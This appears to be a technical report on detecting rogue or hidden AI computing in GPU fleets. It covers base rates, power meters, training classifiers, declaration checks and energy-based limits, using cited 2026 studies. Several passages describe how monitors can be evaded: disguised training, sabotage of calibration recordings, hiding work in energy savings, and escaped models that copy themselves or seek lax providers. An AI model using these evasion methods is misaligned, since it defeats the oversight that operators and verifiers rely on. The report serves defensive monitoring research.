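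Across all data centres, the change is likely to be smaller. The IEA expects their electricity use to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that of AI-focused centres to triple, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* describes a scenario in which AI centres use about as much electricity as other data centres by 2030. Together, these figures imply that AI centres used about a third of the total in 2025. If AI's share of machines matched its share of electricity use, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 3 to about 2. But AI chips use much more power than ordinary servers, so AI machines are a smaller share by number and the true ratios are probably higher.

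Such an average hides large differences between sites. The clue was already almost useless in data centres that train and serve models, but it still helps on a network of web servers or accounting machines, where AI may be rare. An inspector should therefore compare a machine with others of the same type at the same site.

A more specific sign can become more useful as AI grows. Suppose a rogue job is certain to involve training, and the share of legitimate AI machines that train falls from 40% to 10% because most new ones serve users. The likelihood ratio for "this machine is training" would then rise from 2.5 to 10. This would help someone looking for hidden training runs, but not someone looking for an escaped copy that only performs inference, because a growing majority of legitimate machines would be doing the same.

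### Small signals in large totals

So far, the detector has classified each GPU separately and its recall has stayed at 99%. A sensor that measures many machines together, such as a power meter on a building's supply cable, may lose recall as the building grows. The extra power that a rogue workload draws stays the same, while normal fluctuations in the total get larger.

Suppose a rogue workload raises total power draw by *d* watts, and the draw of each of *N* legitimate GPUs varies with a standard deviation of *σ* watts (roughly, how far readings typically stray from their average). If the GPUs vary independently, many of their ups and downs cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is *σ*√*N*. If they all rise and fall together, as they may when working on one large training run, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation of the total is *σN*. Detection depends on the ratio of *d*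 to the standard deviation of the total.

For a meter to match the reference detector's 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate, the rogue workload must shift the total by about 4.65 standard deviations, assuming the meter's readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The table shows what happens if the site grows tenfold, the rogue workload stays the same, and the operator adjusts the cut-off to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

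| Site | Shift in standard deviations | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 4.65 | 99% | 99 |
| Ten times larger, GPUs vary independently | 1.47 | 20% | 20 |
| Ten times larger, GPUs vary together | 0.47 | 3% | 3 |

Real sites would fall between the last two rows. In the worst case, the meter is only three times as likely to raise an alarm when the workload is present as when it is absent.

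Sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, tenfold growth takes just under three years. Measured by computing capacity, the record has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. If companies met demand by opening more sites of the same size, a meter at each one would have the same recall as before.

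The calculation also assumes that the rogue workload adds to the total. If it runs on GPUs that would otherwise be doing approved work, the total may barely change, whatever the site's size. The meter could then detect the workload only by a difference in its pattern, such as the rhythm Kimpson and colleagues look for.

Installing ten meters on the enlarged site, each covering 100,000 GPUs, would restore the original recall for a workload that sits behind one of them. But the meters would produce ten results per reading period instead of one, and if their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per period would rise from 1% to about 10%.

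### Whether the rogue share really shrinks

The calculation for the tenfold larger fleet assumed that the number of rogue GPUs stayed at 100, but nobody has measured how rogue computing changes as legitimate computing grows. The table below shows the results of applying the reference detector to each GPU in the enlarged fleet of 1,000,000, using three hypothetical numbers of rogue GPUs that are not forecasts.

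| What happens to rogue computing | Rogue GPUs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| It grows with the fleet | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| It grows ten times faster than the fleet | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in every row because nearly all the GPUs are legitimate, even when 10,000 are rogue. A team deciding how many investigators to hire can therefore plan for about 10,000 false alarms without knowing which scenario is right. It needs to know the share of GPUs that are rogue only to estimate how many real cases to expect.

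Rogue computing might stay constant if it depended on something that doesn't grow with the chip supply, such as the number of laboratories that make a particular mistake. It would grow in proportion to the number of GPUs if each approved agent had a small, fixed chance of launching an unapproved job and the number of agents grew at the same rate as the number of GPUs. Agents may well multiply faster than GPUs. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If the chance per agent held steady, rogue jobs could become a larger share of the jobs a detector judges. Better training and tighter permissions would lower that chance, though more capable agents might raise it.

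A small share of AI computing takes a long time to become large if it grows only moderately faster than the total. Epoch AI gives the example that if OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it each year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Rogue computing that started at 0.1% of the total and also quadrupled each year would reach only 0.4% after five years. A workload that copies itself could grow far faster than a company can buy computing, but it would need access to machines, and owners would probably complain if it rapidly took over their GPUs.

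Monitoring itself lowers the share of GPUs that are rogue. The number of rogue GPUs at any moment is roughly the number that appear each day times the average number of days they run. If ten appear each day in the original fleet and each runs for ten days, there are 100 at any time. If investigators start finding them after one day, there are only ten, and the precision of a sweep falls from 9% to 1%. A manager who judged the investigators by precision alone would wrongly conclude that they were doing worse.

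The worldwide base rate may also be a poor guide to the rate at a particular provider. Suppose a small cloud company has 5,000 GPUs and an escaped model has taken 50 of them. The base rate there is 1%, and the reference detector's precision is 50%, however many chips are running elsewhere. Much of the world's AI computing is in fleets outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the operational total at the end of 2025, and it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share. If that happens, a greater share of the world's chips would be in fleets whose users can check each job against an internal list of approved work, but an escaped model might look for the providers with the weakest checks.

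### Smaller workloads

The scenarios above count rogue GPUs, but the number of GPUs a workload needs is falling, partly because chips are improving. A model that needs 100 H100s could run on about 40 B200s if its speed depended only on how many operations each chip can perform per second. The rest of the decline comes from algorithmic efficiency, meaning better training methods and model designs that achieve the same capability with less computing.

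The combined effect appears to be large. According to the IEA analysis, as reported by Enlit World, the power needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Better chips probably don't explain all of that, because Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that efficiency gains in training and inference will let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's best. But power per task is an imperfect measure of algorithmic efficiency, because it includes hardware gains and doesn't measure how much computing it takes to train a model of a given capability.

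Given that uncertainty, this example uses two illustrative rates at which the computing a model needs might fall. Suppose one escaped model occupies 100 GPUs in the reference fleet, and the fleet grows tenfold over three years, to 1,000,000 GPUs. If the computing the model needs falls threefold a year, it will then occupy about four GPUs. The detector would flag those four along with 10,000 GPUs doing legitimate work, for a precision of 0.04%. If the computing it needs falls tenfold a year, the model will need only part of one GPU. At a site with a power meter, the model's contribution to the total power draw would shrink by the same factor while the total grew.

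Legitimate users benefit from the same improvements, but they have used the freed computing power to run more AI, and the growth figures already reflect that. If each rogue workload needed a third as many GPUs every year while the total number of chips grew 2.1 times, the number of rogue workloads would have to grow about 6.3 times a year to keep the same share of GPUs.

A rogue system might use the savings in the same way. An agent with a fixed task would need fewer machines as efficiency improved, but one that used every machine it could get would keep all 100 GPUs and run about 27 copies of itself instead of one. In the second case, the base rate by GPU would be no lower than before, and failing to detect the agent could do much more harm.

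A model that shrinks from 100 GPUs to four is still one job in one account, so a detector that checks jobs against a list of approved work is just as likely to find it, but a rule based on workload size is less likely to. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, far below a reporting threshold set at 10^26.

Smaller workloads can also run in more places. A model that once needed a rack of data-centre GPUs might fit on a workstation or an office server that no AI monitoring covers. Monitoring those machines too would increase the number of units checked and the number of false alarms. On many of them, though, running any AI would still be unusual enough to count as evidence of a rogue workload.

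## Laboratory tests of classifiers that recognise AI training

The reference detector's 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported that a real classifier came fairly close, with a measured 98.9% recall and 3.06% false-positive rate. Their classifier recognises training but does not detect whether anyone approved it.

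### Telemetry from nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari collected their telemetry from nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their corpus contains 867 training runs, 421 of which they had disguised, and 352 inference runs. The remaining 185 runs covered scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

The researchers cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as average power draw, how fast memory use rises, and whether the power readings follow a repeating pattern. The classifier is a random forest, which gives the most common answer among 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window using a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The researchers divided the runs into five groups and tested the forest on each group after fitting it to the other four. They kept all the windows from a run in the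 same group, so the forest was never tested on a run it had been fitted to. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not.

An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds that a workload is training by about 32 (0.989/0.0306), which gives 97.4% precision in a corpus that is mostly training. If the 100 rogue GPUs in the reference fleet were all training a model and none of the 99,900 legitimate ones were, the classifier would flag 99 rogue GPUs and 3,057 legitimate ones. Its precision would then be about 3%.

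That assumes one verdict per GPU. Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more. A monitor using short windows could therefore raise an alarm within seconds of a run starting, but it would also have more chances to raise a false one.

The 3.06% false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with Rahman and Tajdari's results on undisguised runs. On those runs, they report 100% accuracy when the forest had learned from all nine GPU models, and at least 99.4% on a GPU model that was new to it. Every disguised run was a training run, so disguised runs could cause misses but not false alarms, and the false alarms must have come from undisguised runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a forest that has learned from disguised training is more likely to flag ordinary inference, which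 a later test of other classifiers makes more plausible.

The rate could also be quite different in a real data centre, where the mix of legitimate work would differ. When the researchers trained a classifier only on undisguised runs and left out one kind of work at a time, it averaged 97.6% accuracy on the missing kind. They acknowledge that their dataset contains no inference servers handling many users at once, no data-processing pipelines and no predictive analytics. Inference for many users is probably the most common job in a data centre that serves a chatbot.

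Some legitimate work closely resembles training. In a separate experiment, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many calculations each performed per byte of data moved to or from memory. For 101 of them (35%), this ratio fell within the range typical of training. The researchers had picked the configurations as difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate for a normal data centre. The overlap means that a simple rule based on this ratio would fail, so their classifier also uses changes in the readings over time.

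### A probe on the power cable

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) measures current with a probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 instead of using telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, at about ten million samples per second. The recordings cover 17 families of open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Each model family has ten recordings of inference and 30 of training, ten for each of three training methods.

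The classifier is again a random forest. Its first stage separates AI from other computing, and its second separates training from inference. It correctly classified 97% of recordings from model families that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update at the end of each step, which inference lacks. The speed of the GPU's memory limits this update, so the current becomes quieter than during the calculations before and after it. Accuracy was still about 95% after the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so the signal is slow enough for cheaper equipment to pick up.

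The false-positive rate cannot be calculated from the 97% accuracy alone. That accuracy means about 28 errors in 930 recordings, 420 of which were not training. The false-positive rate would be 6.7% if all 28 errors were honest inference or non-AI work that the forest labelled as training, and zero if they were all missed training runs or confusions between inference and non-AI work. For the reference fleet, that range runs from no false alarms to about 6,700.

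In both studies, disguise lowered the detection rate, to below half in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost detections by adding a rule that changes the forest's label from inference to training if the current dips briefly, as it does during a weight update. They set the rule's cut-off at the lowest value that relabelled none of their honest inference or non-AI recordings, so the rule was guaranteed to add no false alarms on those recordings.

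*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports a fairer, "out-of-fold" test in an appendix, in which the researchers set the cut-off on some of the honest recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. The rule then added 0.6 percentage points to the false-positive rate of a classifier that had learned only from honest recordings, and 1.4 and 2.5 points to the rates of two classifiers that had also learned from disguised training. In the reference fleet, 2.5 points would mean about 2,500 false alarms beyond those the forest produced by itself. A team might still accept them, because the rule raised detection of the hardest disguise from 48–88% to at least 98%.

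The probe requires physical access to the machine, and telemetry requires chips and software that the operator can't tamper with. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to avoid both requirements. The method sends a GPU puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the GPU is busy with something else. In one version, the GPU must keep 60 gigabytes of random data in its own memory and respond to queries about it at unpredictable times. If the operator moves the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the response takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

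Monfared and colleagues ran these puzzles alongside language models performing inference and found that larger models generally caused longer delays. The delays show that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training or performing inference. The researchers didn't set cut-offs or measure false-positive and false-negative rates, so precision can't be calculated for any base rate. The method might help check machines that are supposed to be idle, but in a fleet that serves models all day, nearly every GPU would be busy.

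### The same classifiers on new recordings

Testing a classifier on fresh data from another researcher predicts its errors in use better than testing it on its own corpus. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November 2026 study by Kimpson that mainly concerns a different kind of detector, includes such a test. Kimpson refitted two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers using their published recordings and method, then applied both to his own recordings of an H200. One classifier had learned only from honest workloads, while the other was "hardened", meaning that its examples of training included disguised runs.

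The new recordings separate two phases of inference. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates its answer one token at a time (decode), a token being a fragment of text. Like training, prefill involves large blocks of calculation, whereas the speed of the GPU's memory limits decode. The table gives the share of five-second windows that each classifier labelled as training.

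| New recordings | Learned from honest work only | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Disguised training, first run | 100% | 100% |
| Disguised training, second run | 0% | 100% |
| Disguised training, third run | 100% | 100% |

The hardened classifier caught every disguised run but also flagged every window of legitimate prefill. Both classifiers had trained on 170 recordings of inference from Gargiulo and Kulp's corpus, all of which resembled prefill, so unfamiliarity with prefill doesn't fully explain the false positives. Neither classifier had seen decode, yet they made no mistakes on it. The new recordings used a much smaller model than any in the original corpus (168 million parameters, against at least 4 billion) and a different setup of the recording equipment, either of which could have contributed to the false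 positives.

The 100% figure is uncertain. Kimpson's version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their 97%. All 170 prefill windows also came from a single run, so the classifier flagged one legitimate job 170 times. A different model or prompt length might have given a much lower rate.

But the average false positive rate could have hidden this problem. Before looking at the disguised runs, the study required each classifier to flag no more than 20% of legitimate inference. The hardened classifier passed with 16.7% because the recordings contained five windows of decode for every window of prefill. With equal amounts of each, it would have flagged 50% and failed.

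A classifier can also make this mistake without hardening. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson made 300 more recordings to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, none of them of disguised training, and fitted another forest. He set its cut-off using decode and idle recordings. The forest flagged 0% of decode and 100% of prefill, so a test on decode alone would have shown no false alarms.

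Fitting a classifier to examples that include the right kinds of legitimate work seems to reduce false positives. Another classifier in the study, fitted partly to the prefill recordings, flagged 4% of them rather than 100%. This test is optimistic because the classifier had already seen those recordings.

### The price of catching disguised training

Hardening widens the range of signals that a classifier labels as training. Disguised training is meant to look like other work, so the added signals resemble those of honest jobs, and the classifier may mistake honest jobs for training if they are unlike any of its examples. One remedy is to collect more honest examples at the same time. Rahman and Tajdari did this in their last round of hardening, adding recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre GPUs.

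Suppose that 10% of the reference fleet's legitimate GPUs are doing prefill like that in the new recordings, and that neither of the two refitted classifiers flags any other legitimate GPU. The classifier trained only on honest work would produce about 240 false alarms, and the hardened one 9,990. If missing a rogue GPU is as harmful as making 500 needless checks, the extra 9,750 checks are worthwhile only if hardening finds at least 20 more of the fleet's 100 rogue GPUs. Whether it would depends on how many of them use a disguise that the first classifier misses, and nobody has data on this.

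The provider could reduce the work of handling these false alarms by learning that prefill triggers them and clearing all such jobs together. But this would also clear any hidden training that the classifier could not distinguish from prefill, undoing some of the benefit of hardening.

A regulator might still prefer the hardened classifier, but a classifier that flags all prompt processing would flag nearly every customer of a cloud provider whose main business is inference.

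### Training and approval

Rahman and Tajdari define their classifier's task as answering "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?" The question suits the agreements they have in mind, some of which would restrict large training runs and allow inference. At a site that has agreed to run only inference, any training is a reason to investigate. In most large AI fleets, though, some GPUs are training models with full approval, and a perfect classifier will flag all of them.

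The 3% precision figure assumed that no legitimate GPU was training. The next table gives results without that assumption, at the same error rates. It also includes the case where the 100 rogue GPUs are running inference, as an escaped copy of a model might.

| Share of legitimate GPUs that are training | False alarms | Precision if rogue GPUs are training | Precision if rogue GPUs perform inference |
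|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,057 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 12,631 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 41,355 | 0.2% | 0.007% |

A better classifier would hardly change the bottom row. If 40% of legitimate GPUs are training, a classifier with no errors would flag 39,960 of them along with the 100 rogue ones, for a precision of 0.25% instead of 0.24%. Nearly all the false alarms in that row are legitimate GPUs that the classifier correctly identified as training.

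The classifier's alarms do not help detect rogue inference, because it is built to recognise training and puts rogue and legitimate inference in the same class. If no legitimate GPU is training, it flags about 3% of rogue and legitimate GPUs alike, so the chance that a flagged GPU is rogue stays at the base rate of 0.1%. If 10% or 40% of legitimate GPUs are training, the chance that a flagged GPU is rogue falls below the base rate.

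The label also doesn't indicate the size of a training run. In Rahman and Tajdari's corpus, training covers everything from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. A customer who adjusts a small model for an afternoon would therefore trigger the same alert as a large hidden run. To apply a reporting threshold such as 10^26 operations, someone would have to add up the computing across all the GPUs and days involved. The experiments never used more than eight GPUs at once, so they don't show how well the classifier works on runs of that size.

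A list of approved jobs can help investigators rule out some false alarms. Suppose 10% of the fleet's legitimate GPUs are training and the list correctly identifies all of them. Investigators can then dismiss the alarms from those GPUs, which leaves 2,751 false alarms and raises precision from 0.8% to about 3.5%. However, they would also dismiss alarms from an unapproved training run inside an account with permission to train. And if a rogue job is running inference on a GPU listed for inference, the classifier will not flag it and its activity will match the list.

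## Laboratory tests of checking work against a declaration

A monitor can check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, instead of learning what training looks like. This is a form of anomaly detection, which struggles when nobody can list everything that counts as normal. Sommer and Paxson made that argument about network intrusions in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). On an office network, people install new programs and visit new sites every day, so most departures from past activity are harmless.

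*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites their argument and suggests a way around it. If an agreement requires the operator to declare every workload, only declared workloads are permitted and anything else is an anomaly by rule. The monitor then checks whether a workload was declared rather than whether it is unusual.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a declaration by storing a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to match this fingerprint to its declared workloads. Kimpson's study instead measures the electric current a GPU draws.

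### A reference recorded from one GPU

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work consisted of decode and prefill by a small language model, plus idle time. The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a new observation from the examples used to fit it. Observations unlike those examples separate quickly and get high scores. The forest was fitted only to five-second windows of declared work, which included no model training.

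Kimpson set the cut-off at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a second set of recordings of declared work. On a separate test day, the detector flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. It also flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises, including one that ran training in the spare capacity left by declared inference. Those detection rates come from the data Kimpson used to develop the method, and the five disguises did not include the one that had lowered detection most in earlier studies.

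The 0.6% false-positive rate depends on how long jobs run. Across five recordings of decode, each about 14 minutes long, the detector flagged 5 of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its recording. If every job lasted one minute and its first window always triggered the detector, the rate would be about 8%. For a service that ran for weeks without restarting, it would be close to zero.

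Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, with a new window starting every second. To avoid reacting to isolated errors, it raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. If the episodes were independent, that result would support a recall of at least 98.4% with 95% confidence. But the episodes all used the same disguise on the same GPU, and in 47 of them an alarm was already active when the episode began.

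### From one false alarm to a fleet

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the reference fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even if the monitor caught all 100 rogue GPUs in the first hour, its precision would be about 0.9%. That is a tenth of the precision of the reference detector, which judges each GPU only once. If each alarm took one person ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 people would have to be working at any moment.

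A single alarm is weak evidence for any particular rate. If false alarms occur at random moments, the 90% confidence interval for the whole fleet runs from about 600 to 54,000 an hour. The alarm also occurred while the GPU was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, so the result provides little information about a fleet that spends most of its time serving customers.

### How much alarm-free recording is enough

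The monitor raised no alarms on declared inference, but the test covered only 0.475 hours of it, a little under half an hour. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−*λT*)

This chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*, or 6.3 alarms an hour when *T* is 0.475 hours. The result therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 6.3 alarms an hour. Across the reference fleet, this would allow up to 630,000 false alarms an hour.

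A classifier that Kimpson tested on the same recordings raised three alarms, which is also a rate of 6.3 an hour. The declaration check may well be better, but half an hour of inference is barely enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose an operator wanted to show that the monitor raises less than one false alarm per GPU per year. Under the same assumption, the amount of recording needed depends on how many false alarms occur during the test.

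| False alarms during the test | Recording needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 GPU-years |
| 1 | 4.7 GPU-years |
| 2 | 6.3 GPU-years |
| 5 | 10.5 GPU-years |

Three GPU-years is about 26,000 GPU-hours, or 55,000 times as much inference as the test day. Even a monitor that met this standard could produce up to 274 false alarms a day in the reference fleet.

A thousand GPUs could complete the recording in about 26 hours, but that might not be a good test. GPUs that share software and a cooling system may trigger false alarms for the same reason, and a single day would miss anything that happens only once a month. Conditions changed from day to day even in Kimpson's small study, where the detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% of those recorded the following day. Spreading the same number of GPU-hours over several weeks would probably reveal more.

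The whole reference fleet would accumulate three GPU-years in 16 minutes. But testers would first have to establish that none of its GPUs was running a rogue workload, or they could count true alarms as false ones.

### A noisy failure and a silent one

The detector learns from one set of recordings, and a separate set determines its cut-off. Kimpson tested what happens when one or both sets omit a declared workload. The results below are for training hidden alongside inference and for a GPU that was idle, as declared.

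| Detector learned from | Recordings that fixed the cut-off | Cut-off | Hidden training flagged | Time in alarm while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | 0.629 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | 99.97% |
| Decode | Decode and idle | 0.786 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, idle time is missing from both sets, so the detector gives idle windows high scores and stays in alarm almost continuously. This makes the monitor useless on idle GPUs, but the problem is easy to notice if someone tracks how long alarms last. Counting new alarms would be misleading, because the monitor raised only four in 8.35 hours of idle time and hardly ever cleared them.

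In the third row, idle time is missing from the examples but present in the recordings used to set the cut-off. Idle time scores high, which raises the cut-off until 95% of those recordings pass. Hidden training scores below the raised cut-off, so it passes too. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms on the test day. A manager who compared monitors by counting false alarms would choose this one over the working version, which raised one.

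A dishonest operator could keep the detector from flagging hidden training by running some training while the verifier records declared work. Kimpson simulated this by adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the cut-off. The detector then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Its false-positive rate also fell, so the verifier could not detect the sabotage from the alarm record. The verifier therefore has to control the recording session and be sure that the GPU is running only declared work during it.

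### Tests with known positives

A verifier can test whether a quiet monitor is functioning by giving it work that it should flag. Kimpson ran this kind of test with ordinary, undisguised training. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows and the silent one in the last row of the table flagged 0.17%, so one such test would have exposed the failure.

Testing the detector on ordinary training would not have exposed the sabotage. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, the detector still flagged over 99.6% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. Ordinary training scores well above declared work, so it can still exceed a raised cut-off when training that imitates declared work more closely falls below it. A useful test workload needs to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does.

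The margin is small even when the recordings are complete. The hidden run closest to the cut-off scored as low as 0.658. The cut-off was 0.629, but it could have been as high as 0.641 with a different sample of the same calibration recordings.

The number of tests also limits how confident a verifier can be in a monitor's recall. If the monitor flags all 29 of 29 known positives, the verifier can be 95% confident that the monitor's recall is at least 90% for that kind of work. Showing at least 99% recall with the same confidence takes 299 out of 299. These figures assume independent tests, so repeating one job 299 times on one GPU would prove much less. The results also would not apply to other disguises, and the verifier would have to repeat the tests after any change to the cut-off.

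### When legitimate work multiplies and changes

Kimpson's list of declared work included only two phases of inference by one model, and idle time. An operator that serves many models to many customers would have a much longer list, and every item would need its own recordings. The study did not test how recording effort and accuracy change as the list grows.

Any workload missing from the recordings could cause many false alarms. When Kimpson left out prefill, the detector flagged every window of it. Suppose a verifier has recorded nearly all the workloads in the reference fleet, and the missing ones occupy 1% of its legitimate GPUs. If the monitor treats them as it treated prefill, it will keep flagging those 999 GPUs, as many as the reference detector wrongly flags, until someone records the missing workloads.

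Workloads also change after the verifier has recorded them. In a rougher test, Kimpson fitted a detector to ten windows from about four minutes of decode. It flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of decode from other days. The main detector, which had examples from several sessions, remained stable on decode over the five recording days. These results don't show how it would perform on a new model or after a software update, and a fast-growing AI company might introduce both every week.

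Approved training may be the greatest difficulty, since a complete set of examples would have to include it. Kimpson added training to the examples to simulate sabotage, but the result would be the same if an honest operator added it. With 50 windows of training added to 680 of other work, the detector flagged no windows from a separate run that adjusted all of a model's weights. It still flagged every window from a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights.

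A verifier could respond by keeping separate recordings for each group of GPUs, so that training would still count as undeclared on a GPU assigned to inference. This requires a declaration of what each GPU will do and when. A company can probably provide one for its own cluster, but a cloud provider cannot if its customers run whatever they like. The verifier would then face again the open-ended activity that Sommer and Paxson warned about.

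The check may have an advantage over a training classifier in detecting rogue inference, because it can flag any undeclared work. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, for example, the check kept its alarm on 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. But if a GPU is declared for generating text, an unapproved copy of a model generating text on it would probably look like the declared work, though Kimpson did not test this case.

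An alarm also doesn't establish that a workload is rogue. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. For example, an engineer might change a job for a good reason and forget to update the declaration. The monitor would correctly detect undeclared work, but the investigator would find nothing rogue. The figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours leaves out such cases, because every declaration in the experiment was accurate.

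### Hidden computing inferred from total power

A verifier could also measure a data centre's total energy use instead of the pattern of its current. If the data centre uses more energy than its declared work can explain, the excess may come from hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing this method could miss.

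The method is imprecise because an arithmetic operation doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of nearly two with the values being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for instance, uses less energy because fewer transistors switch. An operator can run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, while total energy use still appears consistent with the declaration.

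Suppose declared work uses a fraction *u* of the machine's capacity. Each declared operation costs between *L* and *H* units of energy, and each hidden operation costs at least *c*. The verifier is uncertain by an amount *E* about the energy used for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. If the machine can perform *M* operations in the period, the energy total permits hidden work of up to

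*u*(*H* − *L*)/*c* + *E*/(*cM*)

as a share of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Using values measured on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case at 116% of capacity, with declared work occupying 42%. The result can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

That worst case assumes the operator can minimise every source of energy use at once, which may be impossible. In a demonstration, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The true limit for their A100 is therefore between 41% and 116% if the verifier knows only the total energy and the number format of the declared work.

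A verifier that reruns the declared work on its own hardware can measure how much energy the work uses and reduce the worst case to 34%. But this requires knowing how fast the operator's chips are running, and no method of checking that is ready for use. Without that knowledge, the worst case stays at about 100%. The lowest estimate, 5.9%, also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two language-model configurations measured, and that the GPU never cools enough to reach its lowest idle power.

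These results are for single GPUs, and the researchers give no formula for a whole facility. If the percentage stayed the same at every size, the amount of computing that could be hidden would grow in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Fleet of A100s | Computing hidden at 5.9% of capacity | Time for the hidden work to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,900 GPUs' worth | About 21 months |
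| 1,000,000 | 59,000 GPUs' worth | About 2 months |

The 100 rogue GPUs in the reference fleet are 0.1% of the total, far below even this optimistic limit. To detect the same 100 GPUs after tenfold growth, the verifier would need to account for 99.99% of the fleet's capacity.

Random measurement errors would partly cancel across many GPUs, so the percentage might fall as the fleet grew. Deliberate compute savings would not cancel, because an operator could run declared work that takes little compute on every GPU. If the operator is honest and an AI agent launched the hidden job, there may be nobody exploiting the uncertainty on purpose. An outside verifier would still have to allow for deliberate exploitation, since it couldn't tell an honest operator from a dishonest one.

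This uncertainty results from designing the test to avoid false alarms. The test raises an alarm only when energy use exceeds the most that honest declared work could require, so if the energy limits are right, it never flags an honest operator.

### Unapproved agents on office computers

An organisation's list of approved tools can serve as the declaration for an office computer. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested Agent Detector, a program that searches Windows computers for AI agents the organisation has not approved. Employees install most such agents to get work done, so finding one rarely means that an AI system has escaped control.

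The program looks for a process that communicates with a known AI service and runs commands on the computer. It uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. The researchers compared it with two simpler rules that ignore the service's name and look only for a secure web connection combined with commands.

The tests compared Agent Detector with two simple rules on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", scripts that acted exactly like one of the agents but contacted an ordinary web service instead of an AI model. Each simple rule flagged four of the nine harmless workloads: all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of them, and it found all 12 agents in most of the runs.

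Nine workloads are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If they were a random sample of office activity, a true rate of up to 28% would be consistent with seeing no false positives. The nine also included a harmless script that an earlier version of the program had flagged because the script inherited a setting containing the address of an AI service. Canale and Soulis corrected the rule responsible and acknowledge that the script is no longer a fair test.

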